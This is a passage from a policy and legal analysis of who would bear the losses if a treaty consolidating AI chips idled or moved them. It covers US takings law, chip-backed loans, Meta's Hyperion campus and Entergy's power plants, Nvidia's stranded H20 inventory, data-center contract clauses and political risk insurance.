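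*Armstrong* (1960) fits the draft treaty less well, because the draft mostly leaves chips in private hands. Lenders could still enforce their liens on chips that the technical body had ordered switched off, though few people would want to buy them. The lenders could argue that the government had made their liens worthless and so destroyed them, as it did in *Armstrong*. The government could reply that it would gain nothing from an idle cluster, whereas in *Armstrong* it gained the boats.

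Courts usually judge restrictions by the test in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court suggested that owners of commercial goods should expect new regulation, even regulation that makes the goods worthless. Lenders whose loans are secured by idled chips could argue for compensation, but they couldn't count on winning. Their case would be considerably weaker if the chips could still earn money from permitted work.

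Compensation for lost customer contracts may be even harder to claim. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a buyer had a valuable contract for steel, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the buyer nothing because it had frustrated the contract, not taken it. Lenders who accepted a low interest rate because of Meta's contract might therefore recover only the value of the chips.

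*Armstrong* applies only to the American government. The May 2026 loan also has guarantors in Canada, whose constitution has no equivalent of the Takings Clause.

### Dividing a compensation payment

A payment waterfall is the order in which different parties receive money. In a hypothetical example from *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026), an owner borrows $700 million of the $1 billion cost of a cluster. Feeley assumes that the cluster's resale value falls by 57%, as short-term rents for H100s did between late 2023 and October 2025, so it is worth $430 million after two years.

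Feeley's comparison of $430 million with the original $700 million leaves out repayments. If the loan had terms like CoreWeave's, with nothing due for six months and then equal monthly payments for four and a half years, the owner would have repaid a third after two years and would still owe $467 million. CoreWeave has not published its actual schedule. The government could then buy the cluster at one of three prices: its market value, its original cost less two years of depreciation over a six-year life, or its full original cost.

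**Who receives a payment for a cluster with $467 million of debt**

| Basis of payment | Government pays | Lenders receive | Lenders' shortfall | Owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | $430 million | $430 million | $37 million | nothing |
| Depreciated cost | $667 million | $467 million | none | $200 million |
| Original cost | $1 billion | $467 million | none | $533 million |

If compensation is set at market value, the lenders take all of it, and if CoreWeave had guaranteed the loan, it would still owe them $37 million. At original cost, the owner receives more than the $300 million it first invested, even though it has already rented out the chips for two years. Depreciated cost falls between the two, but it is an accounting figure that may be far from what anyone would pay for the hardware.

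The result at market value does not depend much on Feeley's assumption. The previous section assumed instead that rents halve every 2.5 years over a six-year life. On that basis, the cluster would be worth about $475 million after two years, against debt of $467 million, and about $303 million after three years, against debt of $311 million. In both years, the lenders would receive all or nearly all of a market-value payment.

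Fees and penalties could reduce the owner's share further. If lenders demand early repayment of the May 2026 loan after a default, they can charge a premium. In the first year, the premium is roughly the present value of the interest they would have earned until the loan matured, which could be large. It falls to 2% of the principal in the second year and 1% in the third, or about $5 million in this example. If the parent company were bankrupt, its bondholders and other creditors would be paid from whatever the owner received before the parent's shareholders were.

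### When lenders would support a buyout

Lenders to this cluster would want a buyout at $467 million or more if they seriously doubted they would be repaid. Anything above that amount would go to the owner, so lenders might support an offer of less than half the original cost while the owner fought it. This gives a government some chance of dividing the opposition, although lenders may not want to side against an owner they hope to keep financing.

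If offered market value, the lenders would decide based on how likely they thought default was. Suppose they expected to recover $250 million if the owner defaulted and the full $467 million otherwise. Leaving interest aside, accepting $430 million would be better for them if they put the chance of default above about 17%. Lenders whose loans were backed by a solid Meta contract would probably put it lower and refuse. Those whose repayment depended on finding new customers for three-year-old chips might accept.

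Lenders' view of a buyout depends as much on the alternative as on the price. If the law only restricted the chips and left enough income to cover the loan, most lenders would prefer to keep collecting interest. If the chips were about to be switched off without compensation, lenders would welcome almost any payment, especially on a loan without a guarantee.

Lenders would also care about how quickly compensation arrived. Feeley notes that American life insurers, which are major lenders to data centers, must hold about nine times as much capital against a bond rated single-B as against one rated A-minus. A downgrade could push them to sell even while the borrower was still paying. Compensation that arrived after two years of litigation would come too late to prevent a default by a vehicle with only a few weeks of reserves, so a smaller sum paid promptly could be worth more to its lenders.

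## Meta's Hyperion campus: buildings and power plants without chips

The investors who financed Hyperion, Meta's campus in northeastern Louisiana, paid for buildings, power equipment, cooling and network connections. Meta will own the computing equipment inside, so the investors cannot claim the chips in a default, as CoreWeave's lenders can. Markus' Academy's *Data Centers* describes this division between landlord and tenant as standard in the industry. If a government bought or removed the chips, it would pay Meta, and the landlord would be left with an empty building and debts that run to 2049.

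An AI campus is expensive even without its chips. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a 200-megawatt AI training campus costs $8.2 billion, including $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure.

### The venture and its debt

Meta sold Blue Owl's funds their 80% stake in October 2025. Meta (2025) put the cost of the buildings and their long-lived equipment at about $27 billion. The joint venture, Beignet, issued $27.3 billion of bonds against assets of $30.4 billion, according to *Data Centers* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). The owners' equity was therefore $3.1 billion, about $2.5 billion of it from Blue Owl's funds. Meta announced a cash contribution of about $7 billion from those funds, but that presumably includes borrowed money. If the campus lost a little more than 10% of its value, the owners' equity would be worth nothing.

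Meta has signed five consecutive four-year leases, which run from 2029, when the campus should open, to 2049, when the bonds mature. It can leave at the end of each lease, or give up only part of the campus. If it does, the venture must put the property up for sale, and Meta owes the venture a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the property sells for less than an agreed sum:

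payment = the larger of zero and (guaranteed minimum − sale price)

The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operation, so it covers all four dates on which Meta could leave. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders. S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.

Without Meta's promise, the debt would look fragile. Schmedders cites Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the venture will have $1.12 of cash for every $1 of debt payments. Its income could fall by only about 11% before those payments were at risk, compared with 29% for the CoreWeave loan that requires $1.40 for every $1.

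This arrangement costs Meta more than borrowing directly. The bonds paid 6.58% when the venture issued them, about 1.2 percentage points more than Meta's ordinary debt, or about $5.7 billion of extra interest over the life of the bonds. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet. Accounting rules let it leave out both the later leases and the guarantee, although it is certain to owe money under one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate from the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers have $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion does not appear on their balance sheets. A government that used those balance sheets to estimate the industry's losses would miss most of these commitments.

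### What leaving would cost Meta

Meta's payment would depend on when it left and what a buyer would offer. The table below assumes that the venture repays its bonds in equal annual amounts from 2029 and that the guaranteed minimum always equals the remaining debt. The second assumption roughly matches Meta's similar venture in El Paso, Texas, where Meta set guarantees that start at about $13 billion and decline over time, against $12.5 billion of debt.

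**Illustrative payments by Meta if it left Hyperion**

| Year Meta leaves | Debt remaining | Payment if the campus sells for $15 billion | Payment if it sells for $6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | $24.2 billion | $9.2 billion | $18.2 billion |
| 2037 | $20.3 billion | $5.3 billion | $14.3 billion |
| 2041 | $15.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 2045 | $8.5 billion | nothing | $2.5 billion |

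A law that emptied the campus would cost Meta by far the most if it did so in the first few years. Compensation at fair market value would not cover this cost, because a buyer of the chips would not take on Meta's guarantee. Meta might also have to pay on the El Paso guarantee at the same time, just after losing the income from its chips.

It is less clear what would happen if a law removed the chips mid-lease. Meta might still owe rent on an empty building, or the lease might excuse it from paying. The guarantee applies only if "certain conditions are met" after a lease ends, and a lease ended by law might not meet them. If neither the rent nor the guarantee were payable, the bondholders would have to rely on what the buildings could fetch.

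### Entergy's power plants

The electric utility Entergy Louisiana is building three gas-fired power plants for Hyperion, with a combined capacity of 2,262 megawatts. S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) puts their cost at $3.2 billion, or about $5 billion with the new high-voltage line, substation and other equipment. Entergy normally recovers such costs from all its customers through their bills, so if Meta stopped paying, households and factories that own no AI chips could end up paying for the plants.

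State regulators approved the project by four votes to one in August 2025. Meta's contract includes protections for other customers, according to a hearing transcript from the Louisiana Public Service Commission (2025). It lasts 15 years, to 2041, and sets a minimum bill that covers the full annual cost of the three plants, including any construction overruns. If Meta leaves early, it owes a termination fee, which its parent company guarantees.

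The website New Louisiana says that these minimum payments cover only about half the cost of the new plants. The two descriptions are compatible because the plants should last about 30 years. Meta pays the full cost for the first 15 years, and someone else may have to pay for the rest. If Entergy spreads the $3.2 billion evenly over 30 years, $1.6 billion will remain unpaid in 2041. Meta can also leave its buildings that year, when the third lease ends.

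At the hearing, Entergy's Larry Hand described the plants as a gift to customers if Meta did not renew, since they would be half paid for. Hand said that by 2041 the region would have about 17,000 megawatts of gas plants 30 to 40 years old and another 10,000 megawatts of plants over 55 years old, so it would need replacements anyway. Commissioner Davante Lewis, who cast the dissenting vote, asked whether customers would have to pay the remaining cost if the plants were no longer economical by then. The commission's consultant, Lane Sisung, called that possible but unlikely.

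Hand's argument is reasonable for a closure in 2041 but weaker for an earlier one, because most of the old plants would still be running. A treaty could cause a closure long before those plants needed replacing.

The termination fee also has a gap, because it is based on the plants' projected cost, while the minimum bill follows their actual cost. Commission staff and Entergy both asked for a fee based on actual cost, but Meta did not agree. If the plants cost 20% more than planned and Meta left early, the fee would leave about $640 million uncovered. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that one of the plants is already over its original budget.

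The commission chose not to approve Entergy's contracts with Meta. It can review them later and make Entergy's shareholders bear any costs it judges imprudent. Entergy must also report cost overruns, delays and Meta's electricity use. These powers protect customers well if the project is badly managed, but it would be hard to call Entergy imprudent for failing to foresee an international treaty. Unless Meta still had to pay, other customers would probably bear much of the loss.

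Entergy might have little claim on the government either. Governments, including Germany's, have paid owners to close power plants, but a consolidation law would still allow these plants to run. They would only lose their main customer. That loss resembles the one in *Omnia*, where the Supreme Court awarded nothing for a frustrated steel contract.

The amounts at risk are growing. *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Meta raised its budget for the campus from $10 billion to $50 billion. Entergy now plans seven more gas plants, for a total of ten. BriefGlance's *Meta Agreement Secures $2.65B in Savings for Entergy Louisiana Customers* reports that a second agreement with Meta promises Entergy's other customers $2 billion of savings over 20 years, on top of $650 million from the first. Much of the savings presumably depends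 on Meta staying.

Critics doubt that customers will benefit overall. IEEFA argues in *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) that customers will be liable for stranded plants if demand for AI falls short of Meta's expectations. Arbaje likewise argues in *Meta hides data center info* (2026) that the expansion shifts more risk onto customers, and writes in *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta* (2026) that energy advocates have gone to court over the campus, including its undisclosed energy demand. These critics all have a weak market for AI in mind, but a treaty would expose customers in much the same way, probably with less warning.

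### AEP Ohio's tariff

In July 2025, Ohio's regulators approved a public tariff with similar protections. It applies to new data centers above 25 megawatts that connect to the utility AEP Ohio. Each owner must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years, including a four-year period for building up demand. An owner that cancels its project or cannot meet these obligations owes an exit fee. If a law removed the chips from a 100-megawatt data center after six years, the owner could still have to pay for 85 megawatts for another six years, or pay the exit fee.

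AEP Ohio delivers electricity but does not own power plants, so its tariff mainly protects customers from paying for unused lines and substations. Louisiana's arrangement also covers the plants and lasts three years longer. But the Ohio terms are public and apply to every large data center, while parts of Meta's contract are confidential. A compensation office could work out what a data center owner in Ohio owed by reading the tariff, but in Louisiana it would need access to the contract, including any term that excused Meta from paying after a change in law.

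Minimum payments also increase a data center owner's losses from a shutdown. If compensation covered only the chips, an owner in Ohio could have to spend much of it on electricity capacity it no longer needed. A government that wanted to protect other electricity customers might have to cover those charges as well.

### Reusing an emptied campus

The power connection would be the easiest part to reuse. Van Nieuwerburgh gives power equipment a useful life of 30 to 35 years and says new grid connections take four years on average. A factory willing to move to the site might pay well to avoid that wait. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner similarly argues in *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026) that sites with scarce power can keep their value when their hardware needs replacing. The firm assumes new hardware will arrive, but a treaty might prevent that.

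The building would be harder to reuse. A rack of ordinary cloud servers draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a modern AI rack can draw more than 100. The building's power and cooling systems are designed for the AI load. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example, a 200-megawatt campus holds about 2,000 AI racks. If a cloud company replaced them with the same number of ordinary racks at 10 kilowatts each, it would use 20 megawatts, a tenth of the capacity.

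There seems to be no standard discount for such a conversion, but these numbers allow a rough estimate. Van Nieuwerburgh prices data center buildings at $11 million per megawatt. At that rate, a cloud company would pay about $220 million for a building that cost $2.2 billion, or $440 million if it could fit in twice as many racks. If the $0.4 billion of power infrastructure kept its full value, the two together would be worth $620–840 million, roughly 70–75% less than their original cost of $2.6 billion.

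The earlier calculation of worldwide losses used a 50% discount for abandoned sites, which may be too low for sites built specifically for AI. With a discount of 72%, the loss on buildings and power equipment from moving all the world's AI hardware would rise from $175 billion to about $250 billion. Older data centers that also house ordinary servers would lose less. But if many sites emptied at once, there might not be enough cloud companies or factories to take them, even at these prices.

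Power plants can serve anyone on the grid, so they should be easier to reuse than the buildings. Closing the campus could lower other customers' bills for a while if Meta kept making its minimum payments and Entergy sold the electricity elsewhere. Selling the output of ten plants would be much harder than selling the output of three. IEEFA expects the campus to draw about four times New Orleans' peak demand.

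### Sites that would gain and sites that would lose

Hyperion would probably keep its chips under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The treaty would let a site keep its chips in place if it had at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which need about 14 megawatts, including cooling. Meta plans about 2,000 megawatts for Hyperion's first phase alone. Hyperion could become a monitored facility and take in chips from smaller sites, which would make its buildings and power supply more valuable.

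The sites that had to close would have fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents and draw at most about 1.4 megawatts. Many would be server rooms in universities and offices, which their owners could use for ordinary computers, so losses on buildings might be small compared with those of a large campus. Plan A in *AI 2040* could cause large losses on buildings if it emptied giant sites as well.

If Hyperion did gain value, Meta might receive most of the benefit. The venture needs predictable rent to repay its bonds, so the leases may already fix the rent for later terms. In that case, Meta could renew cheaply while monitored space was scarce, and Blue Owl's funds would gain little until the leases ended. A government that wanted to subtract such gains from compensation would need to read the leases to learn who received them.

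Unfinished sites are at greater risk. Van Nieuwerburgh counts 51 gigawatts of operating data centers in the United States, 36 under construction and another 200 planned. A cap on chip production could leave many new buildings without chips. Van Nieuwerburgh predicts a similar outcome if manufacturers cannot make enough chips. Existing data centers could become more valuable because they would face less competition, while lenders to new ones might not be repaid.

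Both effects could occur at Hyperion, which Meta plans to expand from about two gigawatts to five. The first buildings could be full of monitored chips while the later ones and some of the additional gas plants went unused. Investors in these unused buildings and plants would have lost money without owning any chips, so they might find it even harder to claim compensation than the owners of idled hardware.

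### Local opposition and Oracle's New Mexico campus

Even a site that suited a treaty's technical rules might not win local approval to expand. In New Mexico, developers are building a campus for Oracle called Project Jupiter. Daily Lobo's *Project Jupiter* (2026) reports that county commissioners approved it four to one in September 2025, despite statewide controversy, and puts its estimated cost at $165 billion. Two months later, about 20 banks were providing a construction loan of roughly $18 billion, which the lead banks planned to sell to other investors, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025).

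The banks lent to a project with a creditworthy tenant and a county permit, but it also needed gas. New Mexico's land commissioner has twice refused the project's pipeline route, citing water use and emissions. The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026) reports that gas deliveries have slipped from August 15, 2026, to February 1, 2027. If the banks had paid out the full loan at 7%, the delay would add nearly $600 million in interest. The actual cost could be lower, since the developers may not have drawn the whole loan or may find another source of power.

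Lenders have good reason to charge more for this kind of risk, but it is hard to tell from market prices how much more they charge. A drop in the price of Oracle's loans would not be enough evidence, because AI debt has also lost value for other reasons. Schmedders attributes a recent fall in bond prices to the enormous volume of new borrowing. A better test would compare loans to the same tenant at sites with and without local disputes.

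Under a consolidation law, lenders would face similar uncertainty while officials decided which sites could become monitored facilities. Interest would accumulate in the meantime, and a building's value could depend almost entirely on the decision. Governments could reduce these losses by naming the approved sites early, but owners of the rejected sites and their lenders would then have a clear reason to oppose the law.

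## Nvidia's H20 chip and contracts that new law makes impossible

The US government has already stranded a large stock of AI chips by changing the law. Nvidia made its H20 chip weak enough to sell in China under American export controls. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license for those sales, and on April 14 it said the rule would last indefinitely. Nvidia first estimated the cost at $5.5 billion, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

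Nvidia (2025) reported a final charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and supplies that it had already agreed to buy. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, with some Chinese customers stocking up early, so the charge was about as large as its sales of the chip. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told investors that the inventory "cannot be sold or repurposed", as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia could absorb the loss, which was about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter.

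### From the H20 to the H200

In August 2025, the U.S. government agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and few sales followed. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. To collect its share, the government had Nvidia route the chips through the United States and pay a tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government used a tariff.

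US permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips in China was not enough to get many delivered. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported a month later that China was admitting small numbers case by case, but that most of each buyer's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

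AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026, and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, did not explain why. The US had issued new export rules the day before. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so this stock had nearly as much computing power as Amazon's New Carlisle data center. If rents for a given chip halve every 2.5 years, as in the earlier calculation, a year in storage cuts a chip's starting rent by about a quarter.

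### Why nobody paid Nvidia

Nvidia does not appear to have received compensation for the H20s, or to have sued for it. The only payments under discussion were from Nvidia to the government.

American export-control law does not provide for compensation, and a constitutional claim would have been weak. The government did not take the chips, and Nvidia could still sell them in other countries, even if few customers there wanted them. Courts also generally do not treat access to a foreign market as property. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), a federal appeals court awarded nothing to a company that had lost its permits to import rifles, because its ability to import them had always depended on the government's permission.

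Chip owners would have a somewhat better argument against consolidation, since it would limit how they could use their own machines domestically. But Nvidia's experience suggests that they might get more from lobbying than from a lawsuit. The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Huang. If a consolidation law offered no payment, the largest owners would probably press for exemptions and generous operating permits, but an owner of 50 chips could not expect officials to listen as closely.

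### What the contracts provide

Nvidia lost money on supplies it had not yet received because it had promised to buy them. Contracts would similarly determine who first bore the losses from consolidation. A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing. A change-in-law clause covers new law specifically, and may also specify who pays if the law only raises costs. Power contracts often have a change-in-law clause, and the one in a power purchase agreement filed with the Utah Public Service Commission (2026) runs about two pages.

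CoreWeave has filed its main agreements with OpenAI and Meta with the US securities regulator. Neither published text has a separate change-in-law clause, so the force majeure clauses would probably matter most. The order forms for particular clusters override these agreements and could contain different terms.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, treats "government actions or restrictions" as force majeure. If the government required the chips to stay off, OpenAI would owe nothing for the service it missed. After 30 days, it could cancel its order for the affected service and get back any fees it had prepaid for later service.

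CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, is harder on the customer. "Acts of government" excuse CoreWeave immediately, but Meta must keep paying until the interruption has lasted for a set period, the length of which CoreWeave has redacted. If Meta stopped paying too early and CoreWeave ended the contract over it, Meta would owe all the remaining fees, less whatever CoreWeave earned by renting or selling the servers to someone else.

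Both agreements cancel fees only for services that CoreWeave does not perform. If a treaty banned large training runs but left the chips running, CoreWeave could still deliver the promised services, and the customer would probably owe the full price. The customer could argue that the ban had defeated the whole purpose of the contract, but New York courts, which would hear the dispute, rarely accept that argument. It would be especially weak if the chips could still do inference. Restricting chips in place might therefore cost the owner nothing until the contract ended.

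The list of events in the OpenAI clause ends with "any other similar unforeseeable event", which suggests that the listed events must be unforeseeable too. A company that signed after treaty talks had begun might find it hard to argue that the resulting treaty was unforeseeable. A tax agreement for a data center in Haskell County, Texas, largely avoids this problem by including "present or future orders of any regulatory body".

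CoreWeave has much less protection as a tenant. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) contains CoreWeave's lease of a 150-megawatt building in North Dakota. CoreWeave must pay rent "without any abatement, offset or deduction" except where the lease specifically allows it. Lawyers call an extreme version of this, in which the tenant must pay whatever happens, a hell-or-high-water lease. CoreWeave can leave early only by paying 100% of the base rent for the rest of the term. It must also pay to make its use of the building comply with the law, including laws passed after it signed.

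The lease provides for a government taking of the land or building, and would end if the government took all of it. The definition of a taking doesn't include the tenant's own equipment, so CoreWeave would probably still owe rent if an order removed or idled only the chips. It might have relief under the force majeure terms, but the published lease omits the definition of force majeure.

CoreWeave could therefore lose its income while still owing rent. Applied Digital expects a similar lease on another building to bring in about $4 billion over roughly 15 years, or about $267 million a year. If CoreWeave filled that building with chips for OpenAI and a law required them to be switched off for three years, CoreWeave could owe about $800 million in rent while OpenAI paid nothing.

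Landlords would find it hard to offer gentler terms because their lenders depend on the rent. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) explains that lenders base the size of a rated data center bond on the lease, so "lease terms function as bond terms". A landlord who agreed to suspend rent after a change in law would probably have to borrow less or pay more interest.

### A five-year rental under two clauses

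In the earlier example of a chip-backed loan, the cluster cost $1 billion and its owner still owed $467 million after two years. Suppose the owner had rented it to an AI company for five years at $300 million a year, and a new law required the chips to be switched off at the end of the second year. The AI company would have $900 million of fees left to pay under the contract. Suppose also that the government paid the owner $430 million, the cluster's market value in that example. The table leaves out interest, electricity and rent on the building.

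**The same shutdown under two contracts**

| | Fees stop when service stops | Fees are due in all events |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays for the last three years | nothing | $900 million |
| Owner's remaining debt | $467 million | $467 million |
| Owner's position without compensation | $467 million short | $433 million ahead |
| Owner's position with $430 million from the government | $37 million short | $863 million ahead |

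Under the first clause, compensation would not quite repay the lenders. Under the second, the owner would collect the same fees as if the law had never passed, so most of the government's payment would be a windfall. The customer would have paid $900 million for nothing and would get no share of the compensation unless its contract provided one. A government could avoid this by requiring owners to disclose their contracts and reducing their compensation by any fees they could still collect. It could then use the savings to compensate customers.

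A shorter interruption could also be expensive. If the law only required the owner to move the chips, and the move took six months, a customer with the second clause would pay $150 million for service it did not receive. With OpenAI's terms, it would pay nothing and could cancel after 30 days. If similar chips were then available for $200 million a year, the customer could save nearly $300 million by leaving, and the owner would lose the whole contract. The customer would be more likely to stay if a cap on chip production had pushed rents up. A consolidation law could reduce the owner's risk by suspending customers' right to cancel during the move.

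### *Omnia* and the companies that rent chips

A customer that had to pay $900 million for idle chips would probably recover none of it from the U.S. government. The main obstacle is the steel case mentioned earlier, the Supreme Court's *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy 18,000 tons of steel plate below the market price, and said it lost $990,000 when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output in 1917.

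The Court agreed that a contract is property and that the government must pay if it takes one. But it held that the government had only made Omnia's contract impossible to perform, without acquiring the steelmaker's promise or the right to enforce it. "Frustration and appropriation are essentially different things," Justice George Sutherland wrote. The Court also worried that if it ruled otherwise, the government might have to pay for every contract it had disrupted by taking over railroads, shipyards and factories during the war. A consolidation law would raise the same concern, because thousands of companies rent computing capacity.

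Under *Omnia*, an owner could even gain at its customer's expense. The Court noted that the steelmaker was entitled to just compensation for its steel, not the contract price. If an AI company had reserved chips at half the current market rate and the government requisitioned them and paid the full rate, the owner would receive the value of the customer's discount.

Two other cases from the same war suggest when a customer might do better. In *Brooks-Scanlon v. United States* (1924), a government order had put a federal shipping agency in the place of a company that was having a ship built. The government received the ship early and at the old, lower price. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken the buyer's contract and owed what the contract was worth.

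In *International Paper v. United States* (1931), a paper mill leased the right to draw water from a power company's canal. The government requisitioned all the power the canal could produce, and the mill went without water for almost ten months. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the mill deserved compensation because state law treated its right to the water as real estate. This distinguished the mill from Omnia, which had lost only a promise from its supplier.

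Most AI companies that rent chips resemble Omnia. CoreWeave's agreement with Meta denies Meta any "right, title or interest" in the equipment. SpaceX leases the chips themselves, so it could argue that its position is closer to the paper mill's, although chips are not real estate. A customer could rely on *Brooks-Scanlon* if the government took over its reserved capacity at the contract price and used it for other work. Neither argument would help much if the government switched the chips off and gained no use of them.

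### *Winstar* and promises by the government

Owners would have a stronger claim if the government had promised to protect them from a change in the law. In the 1980s, many American savings banks failed, and the federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to rescue them all. Regulators persuaded healthier institutions to take over failing ones by letting the buyers count an accounting item called goodwill toward their required capital, in some cases for decades. In 1989, Congress ended this treatment. The change left several buyers with too little capital, and regulators seized some of them.

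In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Congress was free to change the law, but the government had agreed to bear the cost if the rules changed. Because the claim was for breach of contract, the plaintiffs did not need to prove a taking. Recovery was still slow. Glendale Federal, one of the three institutions in the case, first won $909 million in 1999, but an appeals court rejected that award and it ended up with $381 million.

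Nvidia could not make this argument about the H20 because the government had never promised to keep the export rules unchanged. An export license would not ordinarily help either, since the government can usually revoke it.

Under consolidation, a government could offer contracts to owners who moved their chips early. It might promise five years of permitted operation, or a fixed payment if new rules ended operation sooner. This would cost the government little unless the rules became stricter, and lenders would probably value it more than a general assurance of fair treatment. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets an international technical body order further moves or a complete shutdown, so a government that signed these contracts could owe large sums because of decisions it did not control. It would be tempted to reserve the right to change the terms, but that would make the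 promise nearly worthless.

### Political risk insurance

Political risk insurance protects investors against certain acts of foreign governments, including expropriation, in which a government seizes an investment or takes away the investor's control of it. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, part of the World Bank, is one of the main providers. If a government expropriates a whole business, the agency pays shareholders according to the book value of their investment and lenders according to the principal and interest they are still owed. It generally insures up to 90% of an equity investment and 95% of a loan.

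The book value of the cluster in the rental example would be the $667 million depreciated cost calculated earlier. The lenders could recover about $444 million of their $467 million, and the owner about $180 million of its $200 million. Together, that is more than the $430 million they would share if the government paid market value, because chips can lose market value faster than accountants write them down.

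The insurance excludes losses from good-faith regulation that does not discriminate among investors. That exclusion would probably apply to a law covering every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, even if the law destroyed most of a cluster's value. An insurer would be more likely to pay if a government seized only foreign-owned chips, or used the treaty as a pretext to hand them to a local company. Foreign owners might also have claims under investment treaties, separate from any insurance.

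This kind of insurance also does not protect investors from their own government. The World Bank agency insures foreign investments in developing countries, so an American company could not use it for a data center in Virginia.

Export insurance is a partial exception. Some insurers cover exporters whose own government cancels a license or bans a sale after the exporter has signed a contract. Such a policy could have covered particular H20 orders, although there is no sign that Nvidia had one. It would not help a company that bought chips to use in its own country.

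Private insurers could in principle write a new policy for domestic chip owners, but they would have trouble spreading the risk. Insurers normally use premiums from many customers to cover the losses of a few, but after a consolidation law, nearly every large owner could file a claim on the same day.

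## Wartime requisitions and gun buybacks: setting the price

An American chip owner with no insurance and no promise from the government would have to rely on the Takings Clause. Courts would first decide whether the government owed anything, which depends mostly on whether it took the chips or only limited their use. If it did owe something, they would then set a price. Most of the law on pricing requisitioned goods comes from the Second World War, when the government took tugs, pepper and a laundry.

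### When the government must pay

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects movable goods as well as land. A federal program to stabilize raisin prices required growers to hand over part of their crop without payment, 47% in one season and 30% in the next. When the Horne family refused, the government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. The Court ruled that the program's demand for raisins was a taking and that the government normally owes market value at the time of the taking.

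The growers had kept a right to any net profit when the government sold their raisins, but the Court held that the government still had to pay for the raisins it took. A government that took chips therefore couldn't avoid paying compensation by promising owners a share of later earnings. The government had also argued that growers gave up some raisins in return for permission to sell the rest. The Court rejected this too, but it distinguished raisins from hazardous chemicals, which a company may need a special permit to sell. If a law made owners surrender half their chips for a license to run the other half, the government would presumably compare AI chips to the chemicals.

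The Court accepted that a limit on raisin production could cost a grower as much as a seizure without automatically requiring payment. Courts usually judge limits on use under the *Penn Central* balancing test described earlier. Under *Lucas*, there is an exception for a rule that leaves land with no economic use, which counts as a taking. The exception is narrow, since the Court said in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) that even a 95% loss of value would not qualify.

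### Orders to destroy: the bump-stock cases

A law can also make owners destroy their goods themselves, in which case the government never possesses them. Courts are still deciding whether that is a taking. The main cases concern bump stocks, attachments that use a rifle's recoil to make it fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, the federal government classified them as machine guns. Owners had 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, and received no payment.

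In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court rejected the owners' claims. Congress had banned new machine guns in 1986, before these devices existed, so the court reasoned that the owners had always held them subject to that ban. The government had issued ten letters between 2008 and 2017 saying the devices were legal, but the court found that the government had reserved the right to change its position (Fed Circuit Blog, 2021). The court did not decide whether a wholly new ban on possession would require payment, or whether an order to destroy goods is a physical taking.

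That reasoning would not defeat most current chip owners' claims, because no American statute limited the size of a cluster when they bought their chips. Anyone who bought chips after a consolidation law passed would have a much weaker claim, because they would own the chips subject to that law.

In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that bump stocks are not machine guns, which revived the lawsuits. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, Judge Loren Smith (2026) allowed Slide Fire to seek payment for more than 85,000 destroyed devices, which the company values at $350 to $1,200 each, or $30–102 million in total. The government argued that it had not appropriated anything, but Smith held that an order to destroy property can be a physical taking. In *Lane v. United States*, a federal judge in Texas also let a bump-stock claim proceed. Both rulings only allow the cases to continue, so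 the government may still owe nothing.

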